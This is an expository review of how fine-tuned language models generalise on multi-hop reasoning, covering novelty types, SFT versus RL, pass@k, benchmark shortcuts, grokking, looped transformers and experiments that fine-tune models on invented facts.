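# Out-of-distribution generalisation of fine-tuned language models on multi-hop reasoning tasks: evidence and explanations

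## What multi-hop questions test, and what counts as outside the training data

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by linking several facts or operations, where each step after the first uses an earlier result. For example, finding out who employs Ann's spouse requires identifying the spouse and then looking up that person's employer. Language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They acquire some multi-hop reasoning ability in pretraining, when they learn to predict very large collections of text. Developers then often fine-tune them, training them further on a smaller set of questions with answers or worked solutions. A fine-tuned model usually does well on new questions of the same kinds. Its out-of-distribution generalisation is its accuracy on questions that differ from those in the fine-tuning set in some definite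 way, and this accuracy is often much lower on multi-hop questions.

How much lower depends on what "differ" means, and researchers use the word in several senses. A small invented world helps to distinguish them.

### One graph and its vocabulary

| Relation | Facts |
|---|---|
| spouse | Ann → Ben; Carla → Dov; Eve → Farid |
| employer | Ben → Norvik Press; Dov → Tallow Mills; Farid → Norvik Press |
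| city | Norvik Press → Elmstad; Tallow Mills → Port Quill |
| director | Norvik Press → Carla |
| mentor | Ben → Dov |

The people, companies and cities are entities. A fact joins two of them by a relation, as in (Ann, spouse, Ben). A hop is one step of a reasoning chain, here the looking up of one fact. "Who employs Ann's spouse?" takes two hops, from Ann to Ben and from Ben to Norvik Press. Ann is the head entity, Norvik Press is the answer or tail entity, and Ben, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a study of two-hop questions in small models, writes the rule behind all such questions as

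$$(h, r_1, b) \wedge (b, r_2, t) \Rightarrow (h, r_1, r_2, t),$$

where *h*, *b* and *t* are the head, bridge and tail and the *r*s are relations. The ordered list of relations is the relation path, in this case spouse → employer. A path belongs to no particular person: "Who employs Carla's spouse?" follows the same one. Hops can also be operations. If a task is to sort a list and then delete its first item, the sorted list plays the part of the bridge.

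A model can get from Ann to Norvik Press by first writing out the intermediate step, that Ann's spouse is Ben, which is called a chain of thought. It can also answer at once, with Ben represented only in its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its next token. This is called latent reasoning, and it is far harder for current architectures. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tested 41 models on two-hop questions and counted only those for which a model could answer both single-hop questions correctly. GPT-4o then combined the two facts in 92.8% of cases with a chain of thought and in 7.6% without one. The latent figure also varied with the type of bridge, from 84.5% when the bridge was a country to 5.7% when it was a year. Yang and colleagues suspect that writing down the bridge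 helps most, which is plausible because the remaining hop is then an ordinary lookup from a written name. Failing at latent reasoning is therefore a different finding from failing with written steps, even on the same questions.

### What can be new about a question

Suppose that a model's training text states all ten facts, and that its fine-tuning data contain just three composed questions:

- Who employs Ann's spouse? (spouse → employer)
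- In which city is Dov's employer? (employer → city)
- Who is the spouse of Norvik Press's director? (director → spouse)

Each question in the next table is then out-of-distribution, but for a different reason.

| What is new | Question | Answer | Why training does not cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities on a known path | Who employs Carla's spouse? | Tallow Mills | The model practised spouse → employer only from Ann |
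| Order of known relations | Who directs Ben's employer? | Carla | "Director" never followed "employer" |
| A relation | Who employs Ben's mentor? | Tallow Mills | No training question used "mentor" |
| Facts in a composition | Who employs Eve's spouse? | Norvik Press | The facts about Eve and Farid appeared only singly |
| Length | In which city is the employer of Carla's spouse? | Port Quill | Every training question had two hops |
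| Structure | Do Ann's spouse and Carla's spouse have the same employer? | No | Two branches must meet in a comparison |
| Solution strategy | Whose spouse works for Tallow Mills? | Carla | Practised solutions ran forward from the named entity; this one needs a search through candidates |

The questions about Carla and Eve have the same wording and the same path, but they differ in how the model saw the underlying facts in training. Carla's marriage and Dov's job each appeared in some other composed question, while Eve's marriage and Farid's job appeared only as isolated statements. Experimenters create cases like Eve's on purpose. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, 5% of the facts appear in training only on their own, never inside a two-hop question. *DiscoLoop* (2026) uses two graphs that share relations but no entities, and draws its composed training questions from only one of them.

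This difference can determine the result. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, separated people who appeared in composed contexts during pretraining from people who never did. Training on composition helped with unseen questions about the first group but never the second, even with 97% accuracy on single facts. The same model would therefore have appeared to generalise if tested only on people like Carla, but not if tested only on people like Eve. It can also matter which hop uses the unfamiliar fact. The models in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) could handle questions whose first hop relied on a fact not used in composition during training, but failed consistently when the second hop did.

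So success on one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success on another, and a claim that a method "generalises out of distribution" means little unless the reader knows which row of the table it refers to. Some studies test these kinds separately. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) grades questions by whether the path is familiar, recombined or dependent on an unseen relation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies length, structure and required skills separately.

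The rows also overlap. The three-hop question about Carla is longer than any question in training, but its path, spouse → employer → city, is also new, so a model may get it wrong for reasons other than length. An experimenter can isolate length by repeating one relation or operation, as in a chain of mentors. In the "mentor" row, the word itself appears many times in the pretraining data, and only its use in answering questions is new.

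### Fixed solutions and the model's own attempts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Write *q* for a question, *o* for its worked solution, *o*ₜ for the solution's token number *t*, and π_θ for the probabilities that a model with parameters θ assigns. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].$$

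Both *q* and *o* come from a fixed dataset *D*. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token in *o*, given the correct tokens before it. Giving more probability to another valid solution, one that is worded differently or uses different reasoning steps, does not lower the loss.

Reinforcement learning (RL) in its simplest form maximises an expected reward instead:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[R(q,o)\right].$$

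The questions are still given, but the model now samples its own complete solutions, called rollouts. *R* is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A rollout can follow a route that no worked solution contains, and if it reaches the right answer, training makes that route more likely. Sampling beyond the supervised data in this way is called exploration. However, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

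SFT and RL are more similar than their formulas suggest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both as adjustments to the log-probabilities of tokens, each weighted by a coefficient, which for SFT is always 1. Rejection fine-tuning is an intermediate method in which the model samples solutions, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the model is trained on them with ordinary SFT. When *DeepSeekMath* compared methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, rejection fine-tuning worked better with new samples drawn from the model as it trained than with samples drawn only from the starting model. RL, which can also make wrong answers less likely, did better than both versions. An advantage for RL over plain SFT may therefore come from training on the model's own samples, from refreshing those samples during training, or from penalising wrong answers, and comparing only SFT with RL cannot separate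 these causes.

The RL method in that comparison was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question it samples a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G and gives each rollout an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. GRPO also clips the update to limit the size of each step, and penalises drift from a reference model. With eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the advantages are as follows.

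| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |

A single success among seven failures gets a strong push. When all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (The denominator is zero as well, so implementations add a small constant to it.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell out the consequence: the reward-driven part of the gradient,

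$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q),$$

vanishes, and the question contributes nothing to learning. A group in which all eight succeed is just as uninformative, though less worrying.

Groups in which every rollout fails are common on hard questions. If each rollout has a 1% chance of success, eight independent rollouts all fail 92% of the time. With 64 rollouts, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, all fail 53% of the time. What RL can add therefore depends on what the starting model already produces occasionally.

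### Counting success over many samples

Researchers measure what a model produces occasionally with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single attempt. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has most likely become more reliable on problems it could already solve. A rise in pass@256 suggests that the model can solve new problems, and Cai and colleagues use pass@256 as a rough marker of the limit of what a model can solve.

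Drawing just *k* answers and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* without replacement are all wrong. Take *n* = 10, *c* = 2 and *k* = 3. There are 120 ways to pick three answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ gives 0.49 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

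They devised the estimator for computer programs, which hardly ever pass their tests by accident, but multi-hop questions can have very few possible answers. The invented graph has two employers, so a model that picked one at random would reach a pass@8 of 99.6% on "Who employs Carla's spouse?" High pass@k is evidence of ability only where guesses rarely succeed or where someone also checks the reasoning steps.

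### Why public benchmarks cannot settle the matter

*HotpotQA* (2018) is the best-known established benchmark for testing this. It consists of questions that people wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In a sample of 100 questions, its creators judged that 42% required a chain through a bridge entity. In the standard setting, the model receives the two relevant paragraphs and eight distractors.

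A question worded as two hops may need only one. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph separately and could not combine them. It scored 67 F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer), close to the best multi-hop systems of the time. One question asked for the former name of the animal that a certain reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs described an animal, so the question could be answered without identifying the reserve. Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that 27 needed both hops. People's scores fell only from 87 to 82 F1 when they saw just one of the two relevant paragraphs. Better distractor paragraphs only partly fixed the problem. They cut the model's score to 47, but retraining on similar distractors brought it back to 60.

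A model answering from memory can also use shortcuts, and Yang and colleagues distinguish two. First, the head entity and the answer may have occurred together in training text, so a model that has often read "Ann" near "Norvik Press" can answer without identifying Ben. Second, the relation alone may suggest a common answer. Norvik Press employs two of the three employees in the graph, so a model that always names it is right two times in three. After Yang and colleagues removed questions open to either shortcut, measured latent ability was about a third of what a comparable unfiltered test showed.

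Benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that their facts or answers appear in pretraining data. *GRASP* (2026), a study of systems that search documents, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash benchmark questions without any paragraphs. The model matched the expected answer exactly on 39.5% of HotpotQA and on 17.8% of MuSiQue, whose multi-hop questions are built from linked single-hop ones. It may have memorised the benchmark answers, or it may have known the Wikipedia facts and combined them properly. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of memorisation. It rewrote HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals and left the paragraphs unchanged, yet eight models still gave the original answer in 13% to 40% of cases.

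Studies of generalisation face a more basic problem than inflated scores. Usually only the developer of a commercial model can say which facts it has seen, singly or in combination, so outside researchers cannot assign a HotpotQA question to a row of the novelty table. Most controlled experiments therefore use invented data. *PhantomWiki* (2025) generates a new fictional population, with articles and questions, on demand. Cheng and colleagues keep real relations such as "spouse" but apply them to made-up people. Invented data guarantees that the facts are new to the model, but it does not by itself stop the model from guessing a frequent answer, and a pretrained model retains whatever experience of combining facts it gained in pretraining. Experimenters can control that experience only by training a model from scratch, which in practice has meant using small models and very simple languages.

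## Two-hop questions in small transformers trained from scratch

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built the dataset that most later from-scratch experiments on two-hop questions have copied. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a single meaningless token. Every entity has 20 relations leading to randomly chosen entities, which makes 40,000 facts. The training data include every fact on its own, along with two-hop questions and answers built from only 95% of the facts. We call those 38,000 facts practised and the other 2,000 isolated. The model reads a head entity and two relations and must predict the tail entity as the next token, so all the reasoning is latent.

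Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type. With 7.2 two-hop training questions per practised fact, it fitted over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Up to that point, its best score on new questions about practised facts was 9.2%. They kept training it, and the score approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training data. Researchers call this kind of improvement, long after training accuracy has levelled off, grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

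Larger models and larger graphs showed the same pattern, but the number of two-hop questions per fact did affect how quickly the model learned. At 18 per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions about practised facts before it had finished fitting the training data.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much the model must store under two solutions. Memorising everything requires storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. Combining facts requires storing only the facts, at most twice each, for a maximum of 80,000 entries. The model learns the memorising solution first, but weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller, eventually favours the solution that requires less storage. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

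### Why some facts need two copies

The need to store facts twice explains the failure on isolated facts. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, at every position in the text and can draw on the states at earlier positions. Wang and colleagues found which states the reasoning depends on by swapping them between runs on slightly different questions and checking whether the answer changed. In the invented graph, the question "Ann, spouse, employer" goes through two stages. The lower layers look up Ben and hold the result in the layer-5 state at the word "spouse". The upper layers combine that state with "employer" and look up Norvik Press.

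The two look-ups happen in different layers with different weights. So the model must store Ben's job in the lower layers to answer direct questions about Ben, and again in the upper layers to answer questions that reach Ben through somebody else. Training on two-hop questions creates the upper-layer copy for facts used as second hops, but nothing in training rewards the model for making a second copy of an isolated fact.

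Comparison questions are a good check on this account because they also need two facts, but neither look-up depends on the other. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and asked which of two entities ranked higher or whether they were equal. They kept 10% of the attribute facts isolated. The model grokked again, and this time it also succeeded on the isolated facts. Its lower layers retrieved both values in parallel and its upper layers only compared them, so one copy of each fact was enough. In a harder version, the training data never stated the isolated entities' values, and the model had to infer them from comparisons with other entities. It scored 99.3%, against 33.3% for guessing. The difficulty is therefore specific to questions where one look-up needs the result of another.

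### The second hop is the one that fails

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts in both hops at once, so their results don't show which hop caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used four kinds of test question, with either a practised or an isolated fact in each hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated this test on an eight-layer model before examining the model's internals. Accuracy reached 100% when both facts were practised and, later in training, passed 80% when only the first was isolated. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near chance through 3.5 million steps, whether the first was practised or isolated.

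Suppose the training data stated Ann's marriage to Ben but never used it in a two-hop question, while other two-hop questions used Ben's job as their second hop. The model would eventually answer "Who employs Ann's spouse?" correctly. If Ben's job were instead the fact that no two-hop question used, the model would fail, although it could still answer "Who employs Ben?"

Learning to use a fact in the first hop does not teach the model to use it in the second. Ye and colleagues removed a set of facts from the second hop of every training question but kept them as single statements and as first hops. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, while its accuracy on other questions did not fall. The more often training questions used a fact in the second hop, the sooner the model learned to use it there. In three-hop questions, the model could also use an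 isolated fact only in the first hop.

Even the success with isolated first hops depends on the surrounding data. It appeared when 80% of facts were practised, but not at 50% or 30%. Ye and colleagues attribute this success to the way each position in a transformer draws only on the text up to that point. "Ann, spouse" therefore produces the same hidden state whether or not "employer" follows, so learning the single fact already shapes the state that the two-hop question will use. Training on the single statements of practised facts then brings the states for isolated facts into the same format. When Ye and colleagues left those statements out of training, isolated first hops stopped working too.

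A model does not strictly need to see a fact stated alone if that fact appears in its two-hop training questions. One model trained only on two-hop questions still learned to answer new ones of the same kind, though adding the single facts made it learn sooner. Knowing each hop separately is also not enough for a model to combine them.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* first uses the logit lens to investigate why the upper layers cannot use a fact learned only on its own. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. By layer 5, the state at the first relation strongly predicts the bridge entity. The state at the second relation initially predicts only that relation's own token. After layer 5, this prediction weakens and the answer's probability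 rises, which indicates that the second look-up starts at layer 6.

A researcher may be able to decode a bridge that the model does not use. Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge from practised facts 92% of the time while their model was still memorising and could not answer any new questions. The next experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* therefore replaced the layer-5 state holding the bridge in a two-hop question with the state that a different fact about the same entity produced. If both states represent Ben in the same way, the model should still reach Norvik Press.

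Early in training, such swaps usually made the answer wrong. Swaps from practised facts began to work as the model learned to answer new questions about those facts. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, as accuracy rose on questions with an isolated first hop. Random noise in the same place damaged performance, so the model does depend on that state. By the end of training, the model therefore gets a usable bridge from an isolated fact, and the failure must occur in a later step.

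For single facts, very little happens after layer 5. The researchers fitted a linear map (a fixed matrix multiplication) from the layer-5 state at the relation to the final layer's state, and it was almost exact on facts left out of the fit. The same kind of map fitted much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still have to bring in the bridge from an earlier position.

A good linear fit is only suggestive, but blocking attention, the mechanism by which one position reads from another, gave the same result. Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 made little difference for single facts. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first in those layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero. In the lower layers, the block hurt single facts and had almost no effect on two-hop questions.

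When the model trains on "Ben, employer, Norvik Press", its lower layers retrieve Norvik Press and its upper layers learn only to output it. When a two-hop question uses that fact as its second hop, the upper layers must look up Ben's employer themselves, which they have learned to do only for facts that served as second hops in training. Wang and colleagues had concluded that the upper layers hold no copy of an isolated fact, and this division of work between layers explains why training on the single statement, however long, would not put one there.

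### Two repairs

If the diagnosis is right, teaching the upper layers the missing facts in the form those layers will receive them should help. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports an experiment that started from the fully trained model and collected layer-5 states for entities and relations from ordinary two-hop training questions. The experiment fed the pair of states for each isolated fact directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the fact's answer, with rounds of normal training in between. The model saw no new two-hop questions, yet accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question it had failed. This strongly supports the explanation, but the method is awkward as a remedy because someone has to know which facts are isolated and run an extra stage of training for them.

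The other repair changes the architecture to a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once, so a fact stored for the first pass is also available in the second. Wang and colleagues had already tried this by giving the lower four and upper four layers of their model the same weights. The model then learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than practised ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested the same arrangement in two types of transformer, GPT and Llama, on symbols and on natural-language facts from Wikidata.

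| First hop | Second hop | Ordinary GPT, symbols | Looped GPT, symbols | Looped Llama, symbols | Looped GPT, Wikidata | Looped Llama, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | near 0 | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near 0 | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

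The gains are large in every column, but questions with two isolated facts remain the hardest. A four-layer looped model got only about 10% of those questions right. Deeper looped models did better, and a difference in depth may explain why a looped model in an appendix scored about 60%, compared with 84% in the table.

Sharing weights also forces the two halves of the network to use one format. In the looped model, the layer-5 state for a bridge closely resembled the layer-1 state for the same entity as an input token, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). In the ordinary model the similarity was about zero. The researchers then tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights, by training the upper layers to look up single facts from raw input tokens. That brought accuracy to nearly 100% when only the second hop was isolated, but to just 4% when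 both hops were. It also cut accuracy on isolated first hops from over 80% to about 6%. Much of looping's benefit evidently comes from letting the upper layers look up facts, but a bridge in the wrong format can still lead to wrong answers.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, reached a similar conclusion with a block of four layers. With one pass through the block, the model never learned to combine isolated facts. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs (complete runs through the training data), and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes, failed however long it trained. It could identify the bridge for isolated facts but could not complete the second hop, which is the failure the layer-mismatch account describes.

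### When looping is not enough

These successes came from data with about seven or more two-hop questions per fact, and from graphs in which isolated and practised facts shared entities. *DiscoLoop* made the test harder in both respects, with only two composed questions per fact in the first graph and an entirely separate second graph. A plain looped model scored 71.1% on new questions about the first graph and 8.3% on questions about the second.

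The model had found the bridge in nearly every case by the end of the first pass, when the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of essentially 1 on both graphs. But the second pass had learned to look up facts from embeddings, the vectors that represent entities when they appear as input tokens, and the hidden state pointed in a rather different direction from the bridge's embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.27. The researchers then blended the embedding of the most probable token into the state between passes, without retraining. Accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9% when the embedding made up a tenth of the blend, and to nearly 100% when it made up about half. They then built the blending into an architecture called DiscoLoop and trained it to near-perfect accuracy on both graphs.

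However, nearly all of these experiments train the model to predict only one token per example, the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, rewrote the two-graph task as short sentences and compared the two kinds of training. Under both, a plain looped model, an ordinary eight-layer model and DiscoLoop each got at most 1.2% of answers right on the second graph. Zhang and Chen attribute DiscoLoop's failure to how it reuses the first pass's prediction of the answer. It feeds that prediction back into the position that must produce the answer, so the second pass can copy it instead of doing the look-up.

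They therefore designed Baton, a family of looped models that pass on the bridge as an embedding. In the most reliable version, the answer position also has no access to its own earlier guess. That version finished at 99% on the second graph when trained on answers alone. When it was trained on every token, it peaked at 78% on average and had fallen to 49% by the end.

During that decline, the model still answered correctly about each individual fact in the second graph and usually identified the bridge. As before, it got worse at the second hop. In a variant of the experiment that replaced the sampled words with idealised probabilities, accuracy stayed at 99% to 100% when the model was trained to predict only the answer in two-hop sentences. This suggests that training on the other words in those sentences caused the decline. Zhang and Chen do not know how predicting those words damages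 the second hop. Their models are small and their sentences follow one template, but the result makes it risky to assume that a looped language model would combine facts as well as the answer-only experiments suggest.

### Adding facts after grokking

All the facts so far were present from the start of training. Fine-tuning often adds new ones, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* whether a model that has already grokked can use them. They tested only transformers that share weights between layers, the kind that can combine isolated facts. They then fine-tuned the grokked model on 2,000 new facts about familiar entities, together with 8,000 old facts and the two-hop questions that follow from those old facts.

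The model could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately, finding the bridge entity and completing the question with an old fact. When the new fact was the second hop, the model still identified the bridge correctly but failed to answer the question. To succeed, it needed either another long period of grokking or many more examples that used the new facts in combination.

This is surprising if the only obstacle is where a fact is stored, because a model with shared weights should be able to use one stored copy in both hops. The mismatch that *DiscoLoop* found may be the reason. Fine-tuning teaches the new fact from the bridge's input token, but a two-hop question supplies the bridge as a hidden state. He and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish this explanation from others.

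They also tested whether training long enough for grokking gives a model anything that better data would not. For each isolated fact in the test questions, they added training questions that paired it with practised facts, in whichever position the test would need it. They never showed the model the test combinations. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer passed through a recognisable bridge, while the model trained without these questions took about a million steps to settle. The two models then handled new facts equally well. On this evidence, grokking is a slow way of making up for sparse examples, and it does not give the model a general rule it can apply to any fact it later learns.

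A model can also reach high accuracy by a different method. When He and colleagues added only questions that used isolated facts in the second hop, the accuracy curve looked like ordinary grokking, but the correct bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers. After fine-tuning, this model memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

### How far this carries over to pretrained models

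Experiments on this scale can establish causes. When Ye and colleagues removed chosen facts from one position, the model failed only on questions that needed those facts in that position. Karmim and colleagues found a similar boundary with invented biographies in ordinary English, so the main result does not depend on meaningless symbols. It also extends beyond the smallest models. When Ye and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1.5B on their symbolic data, it went through the same stages, though its accuracy with isolated first hops fluctuated a good deal.

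The rates and percentages may not carry over to large pretrained models. Seven two-hop questions per fact is a far higher ratio than in most text. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites a ratio of about 0.5 for the graph behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a public benchmark, and its own Wikidata test used an unusually dense region around 100 well-connected people. Names also normally take several tokens, and Wang and colleagues found that two-token names delayed grokking when many names shared the same tokens. Pretraining data includes many facts in varied contexts, so the sharp division between practised and isolated facts becomes a matter of degree. Ye and colleagues offer their findings as preliminary guidance on large models.

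The mechanism fits what Yang and colleagues measured in large models, where latent accuracy was high when the bridge was a country and very low when it was a year. Text very often uses facts about a country as the second step of a longer description, but rarely uses facts about a particular year this way. This is a conjecture, since nobody has counted those uses in the pretraining data.

Having to answer at once also affected these models' results. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes earlier work in which models trained on the same kind of data to write the bridge before the answer scored nearly 100%, even with two isolated facts. Writing "Ben" restarts the look-up in the lower layers, where the fact is stored. The layer-mismatch account therefore predicts that a fact learned in fine-tuning only as a bare statement should often work as the first hop of a latent chain but fail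 as the second, unless the fine-tuning data also use it there. Pretrained models do show a failure of this general kind.

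## New facts that fine-tuned models can state but not combine

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on invented facts. The facts formed 693 chains from a person to their spouse to the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ → Hay → Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with a chain of thought and once directly. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 examples.

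The test consisted of the two-hop questions about those 243 chains. Training had included the relation path, spouse → birth city, hundreds of times, but both facts in each test question were isolated, as in the hardest condition for the small transformers.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write down the spouse first, so they had learned more than a fixed string of words. Without this step, their accuracy was at chance. Accuracy can miss partial learning, because a model may raise the probability of the right city without ranking it first. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues therefore compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on answers shuffled between questions. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, so the models had not learned even a slight preference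 for the right city.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two fixes on Llama 3 8B, one of which controlled the order in which facts were stored across layers. The second look-up has to happen in a later layer than the first, so facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time. If order were the only obstacle, accuracy would be about 50%. To force the right order, they trained only layers 0 to 12 on first-hop facts and only layers 12 to 24 on second-hop facts, then trained all layers on the two-hop questions, and repeated the cycle once. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

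The other repair added a training signal at layer 10, at the last word of the phrase that describes the bridge. One version trained the hidden state there to predict the bridge as the next token, and another trained it to resemble the bridge's input embedding. Both signals worked on the training questions but did not carry over to the test questions. The small transformers could at least find the bridge from an isolated fact, but Llama did not do so at the layer Balesni and colleagues examined.

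They suspect a mismatch like the one *DiscoLoop* measured in looped models. The fact about Russ trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while the fact about Hay's birthplace trains it to use "Hay" as an input. This mismatch would explain why storing the facts in the right order did not help.

### When direct answers do work

The same models succeed under easier conditions, and each success narrows down what the failure could be.

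Without any fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions directly when the prompt listed both facts, mixed in random order with the facts of ten other chains. The network can therefore link two facts in a single pass, at least when it can find both in the prompt through attention and does not have to retrieve either from its weights.

Accuracy also rose above chance when the two facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of reasoning, since a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can learn to associate the two directly, without using the fact that Hay links them. Adding irrelevant details about the couple between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other chains lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss was still lower on correct answers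 than on shuffled ones. The shuffled answers came from the whole test set, so the lower loss might only mean that the model had learned which cities appeared in the same document as Russ.

The most informative condition combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language. The 17 training datasets of this kind each had about 20 facts and no two-hop questions. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts, answered about 65% of the questions about the real entities correctly, and got roughly 20% of the two-hop questions right. No pretraining document can have mentioned a fictional person, so the model can't have memorised the answers or seen the two facts together in pretraining. Learning rate, number of epochs and paraphrasing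 did not explain the difference from the results on fully invented chains, and Balesni and colleagues leave it unexplained.

The 20% should be compared with how often a model answers correctly before it learns the facts. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) reran a version of this test with 1,380 questions. Llama-3-8B got 8% right before learning any of the facts, presumably by guessing common answers, and 17% after fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 9% to 11%. Latent composition with one new fact therefore occurs in Llama, but rarely, and is barely detectable in Qwen.

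Balesni and colleagues released the first version of their paper in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and claimed in the subtitle that language models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. In the current version, they still report this failure for pairs of invented facts but drop the general claim. They conclude that language models are capable of latent two-hop reasoning, and warn that an artificial set-up can hide an ability just as a careless one can exaggerate it. Two papers from 2026 offer explanations for this failure on pairs of invented facts.

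### Exposure during pretraining

Karmim and colleagues attribute the failure to pretraining. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on everyone's biography, along with extra material about one group, the exposed people, but not about the others, the held-out people. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group, so a held-out person never served as a bridge in a composed example. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about 75% of the exposed people and tested it on the rest of that group and on the held-out people.

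The extra material took nine forms. An implicit two-hop statement gives a friend's birthday without naming the friend, while an explicit one also names the friend. Some statements were ordinary sentences and others were triples, a database format that lists a subject, a relation and an object. The table shows exact-match accuracy for direct answers.

| Extra pretraining material about exposed people | Exposed, one hop | Exposed, two hops | Held out, one hop | Held out, two hops |
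|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Implicit sentences | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Explicit sentences | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Implicit triples | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Explicit triples | 97% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| Implicit and explicit triples | 98% | 69% | 48% | 1% |
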